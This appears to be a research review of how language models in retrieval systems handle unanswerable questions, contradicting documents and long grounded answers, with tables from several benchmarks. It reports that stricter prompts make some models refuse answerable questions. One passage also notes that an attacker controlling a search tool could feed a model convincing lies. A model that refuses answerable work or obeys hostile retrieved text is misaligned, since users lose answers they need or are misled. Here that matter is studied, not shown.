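Their records of each search are more informative. In 125 cases, GPT-5.4's searches retrieved documents that exposed the question's flaw. In about a quarter of those cases, the model kept searching and then answered as if the question were valid. GLM-5.1 did so in 42.4% of 118 cases. The models may have noticed the flaw and answered anyway, or they may have overlooked what they retrieved. Across the ten models, between 40% and 59% of the searches that ended in a reply never produced enough evidence to decline, either in the documents or in the model's own words. In those cases, the model had failed to notice the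 flaw. The experiment supports both explanations but doesn't settle which failure is more common.

### Why a stronger warning often trades one error for the other

One passage about *Brown* might mention the December 1953 hearing and add that the ruling came the following May, so a reader can work out the year, 1954. Another might mention only the hearing. A model that can't tell which passage supports an answer will answer from both when given no warning, and refuse both when sternly warned to decline if in doubt. The warning makes the model require more evidence, but it doesn't make the model better at judging that evidence.

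A warning should cause far fewer false refusals when the model can already detect that the documents lack the answer and only needs instructions on how to respond. GPT-4's results on QAMPARI in 2024 show that a warning can bring gains with almost no extra false refusals.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared two prompts on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. The basic prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages, and the stricter one also told them to abstain if the information was insufficient. On questions with fully supporting passages, the stricter prompt reduced the share answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers lost, 45.8% had been correct.

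Setiawan altered some passages to support a false answer, and the rule also reduced answers based on them, from 58.2% to 41.6%. Setiawan counts this as an improvement, although a model strictly instructed to use only the documents should repeat what the altered passage says. The loss of correct answers is a drawback by either standard.

When the passages lacked the answer, the models rarely needed the extra rule to abstain. Under the basic prompt, they answered less than 4% of the time, except for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% of one set of questions. The rule cut this to 1.0%. The response format may partly explain the low rates, because it required the model to mark each decision as "answer" or "abstain", which made declining an explicit option.

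Muhamed and colleagues found the same tension when they compared models under one prompt. Models that refused fewer answerable questions tended to answer more unanswerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78. Thakur and colleagues tried the RefusalBench prompt on their *Minecraft* questions and found that it made models decline many they could have answered.

A developer also can't assume that two models are equally ready to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions and no documents. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. On Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%, since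 it answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Fable still ranked first overall because it knew so many of the answers. These figures don't show whether either model would notice a gap in a document.

Joren and colleagues moved the decision about whether to answer out of the answering model's prompt. A smaller model called FLAMe classifies the documents as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model combines the two signals into a score, and the system withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. The developer can set a high threshold for medical questions and a lower one where a wrong answer does little harm.

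This raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions the models answered. The gain over using confidence alone varied, and Gemma 27B showed none on one set of multi-step questions. Confidence is a poor guide by itself. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, every model chose the highest level for at least 73% of its responses, although only 40–69% were right.

Joren and colleagues allowed some answers even when the documents were insufficient, because models often got those questions right from memory or by guessing. A system meant to answer only from its documents doesn't need such answers, so it could rely on the sufficiency check alone. It would still block some answers when the documents were sufficient and allow some when they weren't, since FLAMe's ratings disagreed with the human labels on about 12% of the 115 difficult cases.

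## Will a model follow a document that contradicts its memory?

A model usually will if the document states its answer plainly. In a 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted the answer in a single contradicting sentence 98–99% of the time, although nothing in the prompt told them to rely on it. Models follow the document less often when they have already given their own answer, when they are confident in that answer, or when the document makes an implausible claim. In the 2026 test, an instruction to use only the document removed nearly all of this reduction. In another study, which used whole passages and multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible.

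The 2026 test is the strongest evidence against the claim that prompting can't keep a model faithful. But it covers only knowledge conflicts, where the document always contains an answer. It doesn't test whether a model declines to answer when the document lacks one.

### Swapped names and invented passages

The simplest way to create a knowledge conflict is to swap one name for another in a real passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They then asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model faithful to the passage would have answered "Taiwan", but theirs answered "Germany".

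They mostly tested versions of Google's T5 that they had trained to answer questions from a passage, not chat models following an instruction. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. When the passage was altered, a model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. One trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither version. When an altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

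To leave out such confused answers, they calculated a memorisation ratio, the number of original answers divided by the number of original and substituted answers combined. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. The Natural Questions model they used for most tests had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Much of the reliance on memory therefore came from answers the models had just been trained on, and a developer who only prompts a chat model does no such training.

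*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that models resist altered passages because swapping in a new answer leaves clues to the original. One of its altered sentences reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered Washington. A passage that dates *Brown* to 1945 but still mentions Chief Justice Earl Warren, who took office in 1953, would have the same problem.

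The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, listed as such on the French government's website and home to the royal palace. They first recorded each model's own answer, then checked that the false passage supported a different one.

The eight models mostly followed the false passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, they kept their remembered answer only 1.7–15.8% of the time when they saw two false passages and nothing else. GPT-4 kept it 8.9% of the time. The prompt told the models to use the supplied information and their own knowledge, so they were free to reject the passages. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its remembered answer despite a single false passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the question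 gave away the answer, or the claim defied common sense, such as that snow is black.

The models again resisted the false passage when the prompt also contained one that agreed with their memory. With one passage of each kind, they chose their remembered answer 43–65% of the time on PopQA. GPT-4 chose it about half the time even when two false passages contradicted its memory and only one passage supported it. Passage length also mattered. When Xie and colleagues cut the false passage to its bare answer and left the opposing passage intact, ChatGPT chose the false answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%.

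The two methods produce different conflicts. After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage undermines the altered claim, while an invented passage gives reasons to accept its claim. Because the invented passages both read smoothly and cite imaginary evidence, the comparison doesn't show how much fluency alone affects whether a model accepts the claim.

### How the size of the error and the model's confidence matter

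*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the document was. The researchers used GPT-4o to write over 1,200 questions from real web pages, covering drug dosages, sports records, news, years, names and locations, and then altered the answer in each page. Numerical answers had ten false versions, from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. They shifted years by up to a century in either direction. Names and locations had three false versions each. For example, "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

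The first three columns of figures in the table cover questions the model answered correctly without a document. The last column covers questions it answered wrongly without a document, but where the document was correct.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its correct answer | Gave some other answer | Kept its wrong answer against a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
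| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 5.7% |

Wu and colleagues' best-known finding is that models follow wrong documents over 60% of the time, though only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so. The researchers count these cases as errors because they want true answers. Someone who wants answers from the document alone would instead count the other 40% or so as errors.

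The models were much less likely to answer from memory instead of the document when the document was right. This is partly because models often have low confidence in their wrong answers, and partly because many of the false documents were far from the truth, and models followed a document less often the larger its error was. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the wrong information 30% less often than GPT-4o.

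The researchers could also measure confidence for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They used the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. In all six domains, the more confident the model was, the less often it followed the document. The lines they fitted to the results had slopes between −0.1 and −0.45, so a ten-point rise in confidence went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document.

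These results used a standard prompt based on templates from two popular libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex. In a separate test on GPT-4, reported only as a graph, the researchers compared it with a "strict" prompt, which insisted on literal adherence to the document, and a "loose" one, which encouraged reasonable judgement. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often than under the strict one, and its confidence made a bigger difference. The percentages in the table therefore show how models behave with a common template, not the limit of what a grounding instruction can achieve.

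Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to the prompt. GPT-4o then followed the wrong document 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the matching test with one document. Claude Opus adopted the answer in a correct document 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%. A RAG system normally supplies several documents, so tests with a single document probably overstate how readily a model follows any one of them.

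### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

The documents in these experiments are false, but companies often use RAG to give a model correct information it lacks. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six existing datasets without showing them the documents, then kept the questions where the model's answer was wrong and the real passage contradicted it. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage says cholera.

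Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, three open models with published results for all six datasets, kept their wrong answers in only 0.1–6.2% of cases. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring contradictory documents "is not a significant practical problem". Testing only questions the models got wrong favours this result, because a model will probably give up a wrong answer more readily than a right one, although these are also the cases where a user most needs the document.

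Llama-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7B still gave the document's answer only about 77% of the time on average, and in another 21% of cases they changed to a different wrong answer. So most of the errors came from misreading the passage, as in Song and colleagues' analysis of wrong items on QAMPARI.

When a model did keep its wrong answer, that answer was often in the passage. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, a model that remembered Beyoncé answered "Beyoncé". To test whether seeing the remembered answer caused the error, the researchers added it to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama-2-7b kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. The prompt already included an instruction to extract the answer directly from the context, and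 adding demonstrations did not remove the bias.

### What newer models do with a plain instruction

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. In the first, the model is just given a document. In the second, its own answer competes openly with the document. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use. He tested all three on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three closed ones, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

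Each document was a single false sentence. One named the film-maker John Farrow as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which was made decades after his death. The first two situations used 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. In the first situation, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In the second, the model answered the question, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence and the question again.

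The third situation tested 100 of the questions with two opposite instructions. One told the model to answer only from the document and not to use any prior knowledge. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer in every condition except the document-only one.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | After giving its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
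|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

All five models scored 100% under the document-only instruction. That figure and those in the last column exclude answers that matched neither the document nor the correct answer. With those answers included, the document-only rate was at least 91% for each model in each of the three groups. The own-knowledge rates change more, and range from 5% to 63% when calculated over all 100 questions. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.5's 6.1% is 5 of 82 answers and Gemini's 11.8% is 6 of 51.

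Claude and GPT-5.5 followed almost every sentence even without the document-only instruction, so there was little room to improve. The best evidence that the instruction works comes from Llama. On well-known subjects, Llama followed the sentence 72% of the time when it was given alone and at least 91% of the time when the instruction was added, although the second figure is based on only 33 questions.

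The second situation can easily arise in a chat, when a user asks a question, gets an answer and then uploads a file that contradicts it. The full effect requires the model's own earlier reply to be in the conversation. When Jeripity Venkata only told GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said before, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. He didn't combine an earlier reply with a document-only instruction, so it isn't clear whether the instruction would overcome this resistance too. DeepSeek's low rate also overstates how often it kept to its remembered answer, since about a quarter of its replies in this condition matched neither answer.

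The study has one author, and its documents are about the easiest a model could receive. Each is a single synthetic sentence that repeats the question's wording and supplies the answer. A program scored the replies by searching for matching text of at least six characters, so it could miss a short surname. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false sentences contradicted only a guess, or nothing at all. That doesn't explain the high rates on well-known subjects, though, where Claude and GPT-5.5 both followed the bare sentence 98.7% of the time. These limits make the study a poor guide to long or messy documents, but they don't weaken its main result that 2026 models can put a plain statement ahead of what they remember, and will when told to.

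### Why GPT-5.2 did worse on implausible passages

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used harder material in *Task Matters*, which they later extended to GPT-5.2. They started with questions that have at least two defensible answers in real sources, and identified the answer each model gave from memory. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, a real passage that gave a different answer, or a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. For a question about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

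In the document-only task, the prompt instructed models to answer four-option questions strictly from the passage, without using external knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its memory. In Sun and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell further, from 87.4% to 41.6%, although they call GPT-5.2's gap the largest of any model they tested. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.2% on plausible contradictions.

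The gap somewhat overstates how often models fail to follow the passage. When a passage agrees with a model's memory, the model can score well without using it, which inflates the starting score. But a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in Jeripity Venkata's test, which included sentences just as absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

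A third task in *Task Matters* suggests an explanation. When models only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradiction did little harm. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 on passages that agreed with its memory and 81.2 on implausible ones. Jeripity Venkata's test is close to copying, because the sentence contains the name the model has to repeat. In the document-only task, the model had to interpret a passage and match it to one of four options, which gives its memory more chances to affect the answer. The two studies also used different models and scoring, so this explanation is a guess.

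*Task Matters* and Jeripity Venkata also disagree about the opposite instruction. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. It scored 89.2% on passages that agreed with it, 71.8% on implausible passages, and 33.7% on plausible contradictions. When Jeripity Venkata told GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge, it followed 5 of 100 false sentences. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from real sources and gave a defensible answer, so they were probably more persuasive than a bare assertion with a warning attached. The prompt also let models select more than one option, so a model that named both answers would lose marks.

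Stronger wording did not reliably help the smaller models. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks rose from 45.7 with the weakest wording to 49.5 with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. In the document-only task, however, the strongest wording lowered Mistral's accuracy on plausible contradictions from 57.8% to 53.9%.

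The researchers' figures for this task don't support their claim that contradiction had the same effect whatever the wording. In the wording experiment, Mistral did better on contradicting passages than on agreeing ones, the reverse of its result in the main experiment. Something other than the wording must have differed between the two experiments, so neither is firm evidence of how Mistral handles a document-only instruction.

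### When should a model resist a document?

One implausible passage in *Task Matters* recommends treating a toothache by sanding off the decay and putting motor oil on the tooth. A model asked to answer from the passage repeated this advice. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer wrong because it was dangerous, although the researchers had told it not to check facts. This was a mistake in grading faithfulness, but users of a health chatbot would want it to raise the same objection.

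A model should follow the document when the user wants to know what the document says, as when a lawyer checks a contract for mistakes. It should usually also follow the document when the developer controls the documents and keeps them up to date.

Resistance is useful when the user wants the truth and anyone could have written the document. Wu and colleagues point to Google's AI search summaries, which in 2024 included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved satirical or mistaken pages. Xie and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over a search tool could feed a model convincing lies. A model that accepts 98% of contradicting sentences offers almost no protection against this. Longpre and colleagues saw some benefit in a model keeping to its memory. When they replaced a date or number with a name, which made the document obviously wrong,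 the memorisation ratio was at least 83% on familiar questions.

A model can't identify a false document just by comparing it with memory, because a forged refund policy and a genuine new one both contradict what the model learned in training. A model that generally resists contradictory documents will therefore reject some accurate corrections along with the false ones.

Wu and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a method for making models more selective about following documents. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when they have one, and keeps the answer with the higher score. The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut the errors the model copied from wrong documents by about two thirds. But errors from rejecting a correct document rose fourfold, from 2.1% to 8.5%. The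 tradeoff is worthwhile if half the documents are false, but not for a company whose files are nearly always right.

A model could instead report what the document says and add that this conflicts with what it remembers, so the reader would know which claim came from which source. Sun and colleagues tested something similar. They told five open models to combine a passage with their own knowledge, warned them that the passage might be unreliable, and let them select several answers. When the passage plausibly contradicted what the models remembered, they selected exactly the two expected answers at most 2.1% of the time. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

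Jeripity Venkata suggests telling a model to check claims from unverified sources against its own knowledge, but hasn't tested this against deliberate attacks. DeepSeek and Llama often repeated the false sentence even after a warning that it might be wrong, which is a reason for caution. Xie and colleagues recommend checking what outside tools return before it reaches the model. In a system that must answer only from its documents, this keeps out false text without asking the model to disobey its instruction.

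## Does faithfulness hold in long answers and in reasoning?

Faithfulness holds only partly in long answers and in reasoning. When Llama 3.2 90B wrote long answers under an instruction to use only the supplied text, about a quarter of its statements had no support in that text. On multi-step questions, recent models made more mistakes when a document described invented people and places than when it described real ones, but their wrong answers were rarely remembered real-world facts. Most errors in longer work seem to come from additions, inferences and misreadings, and only a few from models following their memory instead of the document.

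The 2026 models that followed a single contradicting sentence almost perfectly only had to answer with one name. A report contains dozens of claims, and at each one the model can add something that isn't in the documents. If 98% of a model's claims are faithful and its errors are independent, the chance that a 30-claim report contains no unfaithful claims is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In a long answer, the model also has to select material from the documents and decide when to stop.

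### Checking an answer one claim at a time

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a long answer the supplied text supports. They gave six models up to 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article, in English, Spanish or Danish, and prompted them with "With this information, tell me about [Topic]".

Their method, CoPE, uses GPT-4o to split the article and the answer into atomic sentences, which make one claim each. "The court decided *Brown* in 1954 and Earl Warren wrote the opinion" would become two sentences. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then compares each sentence of the answer with the supplied text. If it gives a score above 0.7, CoPE counts the sentence as supported. The context score of an answer is

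CK = (100 / n) · Σ I(Sᵢ ∈ C)

where n is the number of atomic sentences in the answer, Sᵢ is one of them, C is the set of sentences that the text supports, and I is 1 if Sᵢ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. An answer with 15 supported sentences out of 20 scores 75.

Tao and colleagues call the other 25% parametric knowledge, but note that it can include new inferences as well as remembered facts. They tested CoPE on artificial answers made of ten sentences from the text and five about unrelated topics, and its average score was within half a point of the correct 66.7. This was an easy test because an invented detail about the same topic would be much harder to distinguish from a paraphrase.

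In English, most models levelled off at a context score of 70 to 75 as the text grew longer. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, scored only about 55. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the researchers suggest that these models' longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the text.

These scores measure what the models do by default, not how well they follow instructions to use only the documents, because the basic request didn't rule out outside knowledge. Someone who asks about a topic may welcome a few extra facts, but a developer who wants document-only reports has to change that default.

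The researchers also divided each text into quarters and calculated how much of each quarter appeared in the answer. All six models used the first quarter most and the last quarter least. Wikipedia articles put important facts near the top, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions. The distribution shifted by only about 5%, which suggests position itself matters. A model summarizing a contract can therefore leave out an exception in the final clause even if every sentence it writes is faithful.

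Unsupported statements became more common towards the end of an answer. When the model was given only 10 or 20 sentences of text, they were frequent throughout, and with 30 to 50 they increased more gradually. A plausible explanation is that the model uses up the supplied material before its answer reaches a typical length, then fills in the rest from memory.

In a smaller test, the researchers swapped the names in all 20 sentences about each of 20 topics. This lowered the English context scores by 2 to 11 points, with the largest drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 76.3 to 65.0. But about 24% of Gemini's statements were already unsupported with the original names, so most of its unsupported material did not depend on a knowledge conflict.

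Answers with higher context scores also contained fewer false statements. That result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers checked the facts against Wikipedia, the source of the supplied text.

### Six ways of asking for the same answer

Tao and colleagues then tried six prompts, including chain-of-thought, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows the context scores of Llama 3.2 90B with 50 sentences of text.

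| Prompt | Main instruction | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tell me about the topic with this information | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Strict | Use only the supplied text and add nothing else | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Balanced | Draw fairly on all parts of the text | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Combined | Follow both the strict and balanced instructions | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
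| Chain-of-thought | Go through the text step by step, then answer | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Chain-of-thought and combined | Follow all of these instructions | 75.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |

The paper's own table gives the last two rows the same label, and the lower scores are presumably those for chain-of-thought alone.

The strict prompt, an ordinary grounding instruction, raised the English score by about five points but left 24% of the statements unsupported. Some of these may be fair inferences, or paraphrases that the classifier missed, so the true rate of outside material is probably lower, though it would still be far above the rate in one-line tests. The combined prompt had the highest score in all three languages and spread the answer more evenly across the text.

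Chain-of-thought prompting raised the context score compared with the original prompt, but the answers covered much less of the article. They were often less than half as long, partly because the reasoning used up the output limit. The context score is the proportion of the answer that the article supports, so a model can improve it by writing less. An answer of five supported sentences would score 100 even if it ignored most of the article.

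The researchers also tested versions of the original and combined prompts on five-sentence summaries. The combined prompt raised Llama's context score from 83.2 to 90.5 on 232 meeting transcripts and from 77.4 to 83.1 on 25 collections of tweets. These scores may have started higher because a request for a summary already implies that the content should come from the source.

### Leaderboards for summaries and long answers

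Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG systems, runs a leaderboard that tests stricter instructions on newer models. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The prompt tells the model not to use internal knowledge or make inferences, and gives it a fixed reply to use when it can't summarise a text. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles that the model declined to summarise.

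When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Models failed more often on longer and more complex articles. These figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026, because newer models have replaced most of those tested.

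Vectara scores whole summaries, so 13.6% is the share of summaries that failed, not the share of sentences that were unsupported. The rate also doesn't separate the causes of failure, which can include adding a remembered fact, misreading a table or drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't state. The ban on inference could penalize reasoning models in particular, since even a sensible conclusion breaks the rule. Vectara also sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

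Reasoning models don't always do worse. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives results from another leaderboard, where a language model judges the answers with annotated examples in its prompt. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had hallucination rates of 6.7% and 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The ranking depends on the task and on what the judge counts as an error, as well as on the model.

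Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes a test called Grounding v2, which checks whether long answers stay within a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an overall score of 68.8%, which averages Grounding v2 with three other tests, covering trivia answered from memory, web search and questions about images. A model that remembers more trivia would score higher without becoming more faithful. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the trivia test and 55% fewer on the search test, which are improvements in abilities other than faithfulness.

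### Reasoning about invented people and places

A summary mostly restates its source, but many questions require a model to combine facts. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this as well when they can't rely on memory as when they can.

The researchers took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a document reported fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the replacement numbers also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

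Some questions had answers stated in the document, while others required reasoning, such as arithmetic or working with dates. For six of the nine models, the table shows overall accuracy and how often wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious documents matched the real-world answer.

| Model | Accuracy, real documents | Accuracy, fictitious documents | Wrong answers that gave the real-world fact |
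|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

The overall figures include questions whose answers stayed the same in every version. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any one question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3 7B Instruct on inference questions. Claude's overall drop was small in percentage points, but its error rate rose by more than three-quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

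If the models had skipped the reasoning and recalled a stored answer, their wrong answers about fictitious documents should often have matched the real answer. Across the nine models, only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that simple recall, in which a model ignores the document and recites what it knows, is not the main cause of the drop. Their measure would miss cases where a model used a remembered date in a calculation and reached a different wrong answer.

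Much of the gap may come from memory helping with the real documents. A model that learned a mission's launch date in training can get the date right even if it misreads the passage, but it has no such help when the mission is fictitious. If so, Claude's 92.3% on fictitious documents is a better estimate of how well it works from a document alone than its 95.7% on real ones. A company that tests a RAG system on famous subjects would overestimate how well it will handle unfamiliar internal files.

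The researchers also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. Documents that mix familiar and altered facts seem to be harder than complete fiction, perhaps because the familiar parts lead the model to recall the original facts. A revised manual for a well-known product also mixes familiar and altered facts.

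Results were mixed on questions whose answers were not in the document. On the reasoning questions of this kind, four models correctly declined to answer more often with fictitious documents, and five did so less often. Three of these changes were statistically significant, two for the better and one for the worse. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that familiar subjects lead models to answer from memory when they should decline. The idea is reasonable, but these results don't establish it.

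Written reasoning made the answers more accurate but didn't close the gap between real and fictitious documents. OLMo-3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 points on those about fictitious ones. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved both scores, but high effort lowered them again. The gap never fell below 3.1 points.

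These gains don't necessarily conflict with the low context scores of reasoning models in Tao and colleagues' study, because the two tests score deductions differently. When a model subtracts one date from another, it can produce a sentence that appears nowhere in the document. MemoReason gives credit for that step, while CoPE may count the result as parametric knowledge. A developer therefore has to decide whether deductions are acceptable before using either result to choose a model.

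### Documents that change over time

Laws and tax rules pose another problem, because several versions can each be correct for a different period. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Airline crew, for example, could bring in up to $100 of goods duty-free in 2012, $300 from 2016 and $150 from 2025. A model asked about the 2018 allowance has to find the version in force that year.

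Nine models answered the test's 3,050 questions under three conditions: without documents, with up to ten clauses retrieved by a search system, and with the documents that contained the answer. When documents were provided, the prompt described them as authoritative and included an instruction to use them. GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose from 35.4% without documents to 57.1% with retrieved clauses and 68.5% with the right documents, the best result in the study.

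The detailed error analysis gives only weak support to the abstract's claim that models tend to follow a confident answer from memory over the official text. When the models had the documents, only 4–5% of their wrong answers either replaced a supplied value with one from memory or gave a date that conflicted with the source. The analysis counts these two failures together, so the share for replacement from memory alone is smaller. The models got roughly four in ten questions wrong under the strict scoring, so the two failures together affected at most about 2% of all answers.

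Misreading seems to have been a bigger problem. In 5.5% of cases, a model answered correctly from memory but gave a wrong answer once it had the right document. Without the document, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly said that a set of rules took effect on 5 June 2016. With the document, which also gave the date in the Bangla calendar, it changed its answer to 2 June. Telling a model to ignore its memory wouldn't prevent an error like this.

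Other errors came from the search. GPT-5.2 put customs changes in the right order 66.2% of the time when it had all the relevant documents, but 31.4% of the time when it worked from retrieved clauses. The system searched by meaning, so it could return one version of a rule and miss the amendment that replaced it.

In the hardest task, the prompt contained a false statement about the rules. No model scored above 28%, even with the right documents, and Sobhani and colleagues take this as evidence that models trust a confident false claim over an official text. But in their breakdown, models with the right documents gave the official value 66% of the time and adopted the false one only 16% of the time. Strict scoring probably explains much of the gap between that 66% and the low scores, since an answer that correctly rejects the false claim can still score zero if it omits the date of the real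 change. And because the false claim was in the prompt, a model that repeated it wasn't relying on memory.

### Why a citation doesn't prove that the document was used

Wallat and colleagues found that a model may answer from memory and attach a citation afterwards. This can happen because a model generates citations the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting text.

Suppose two models report that the crew allowance is $150 and cite the 2025 customs order. One copied the figure from the order, and the other generated it from what it learned in training and then found the order that matched. Their answers are identical, and a citation metric such as the one in Trust-Score would give both full marks.

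Sobhani and colleagues found that models answered 33.9% of the questions correctly with no document, and this ambiguity could arise on any of those questions. If a model cites the right document for one of these answers, the citation is weak evidence that it used the text. Models got another 37.0% of the questions right only when they had the document, so a correct answer to one of those is good evidence that the document made the difference.

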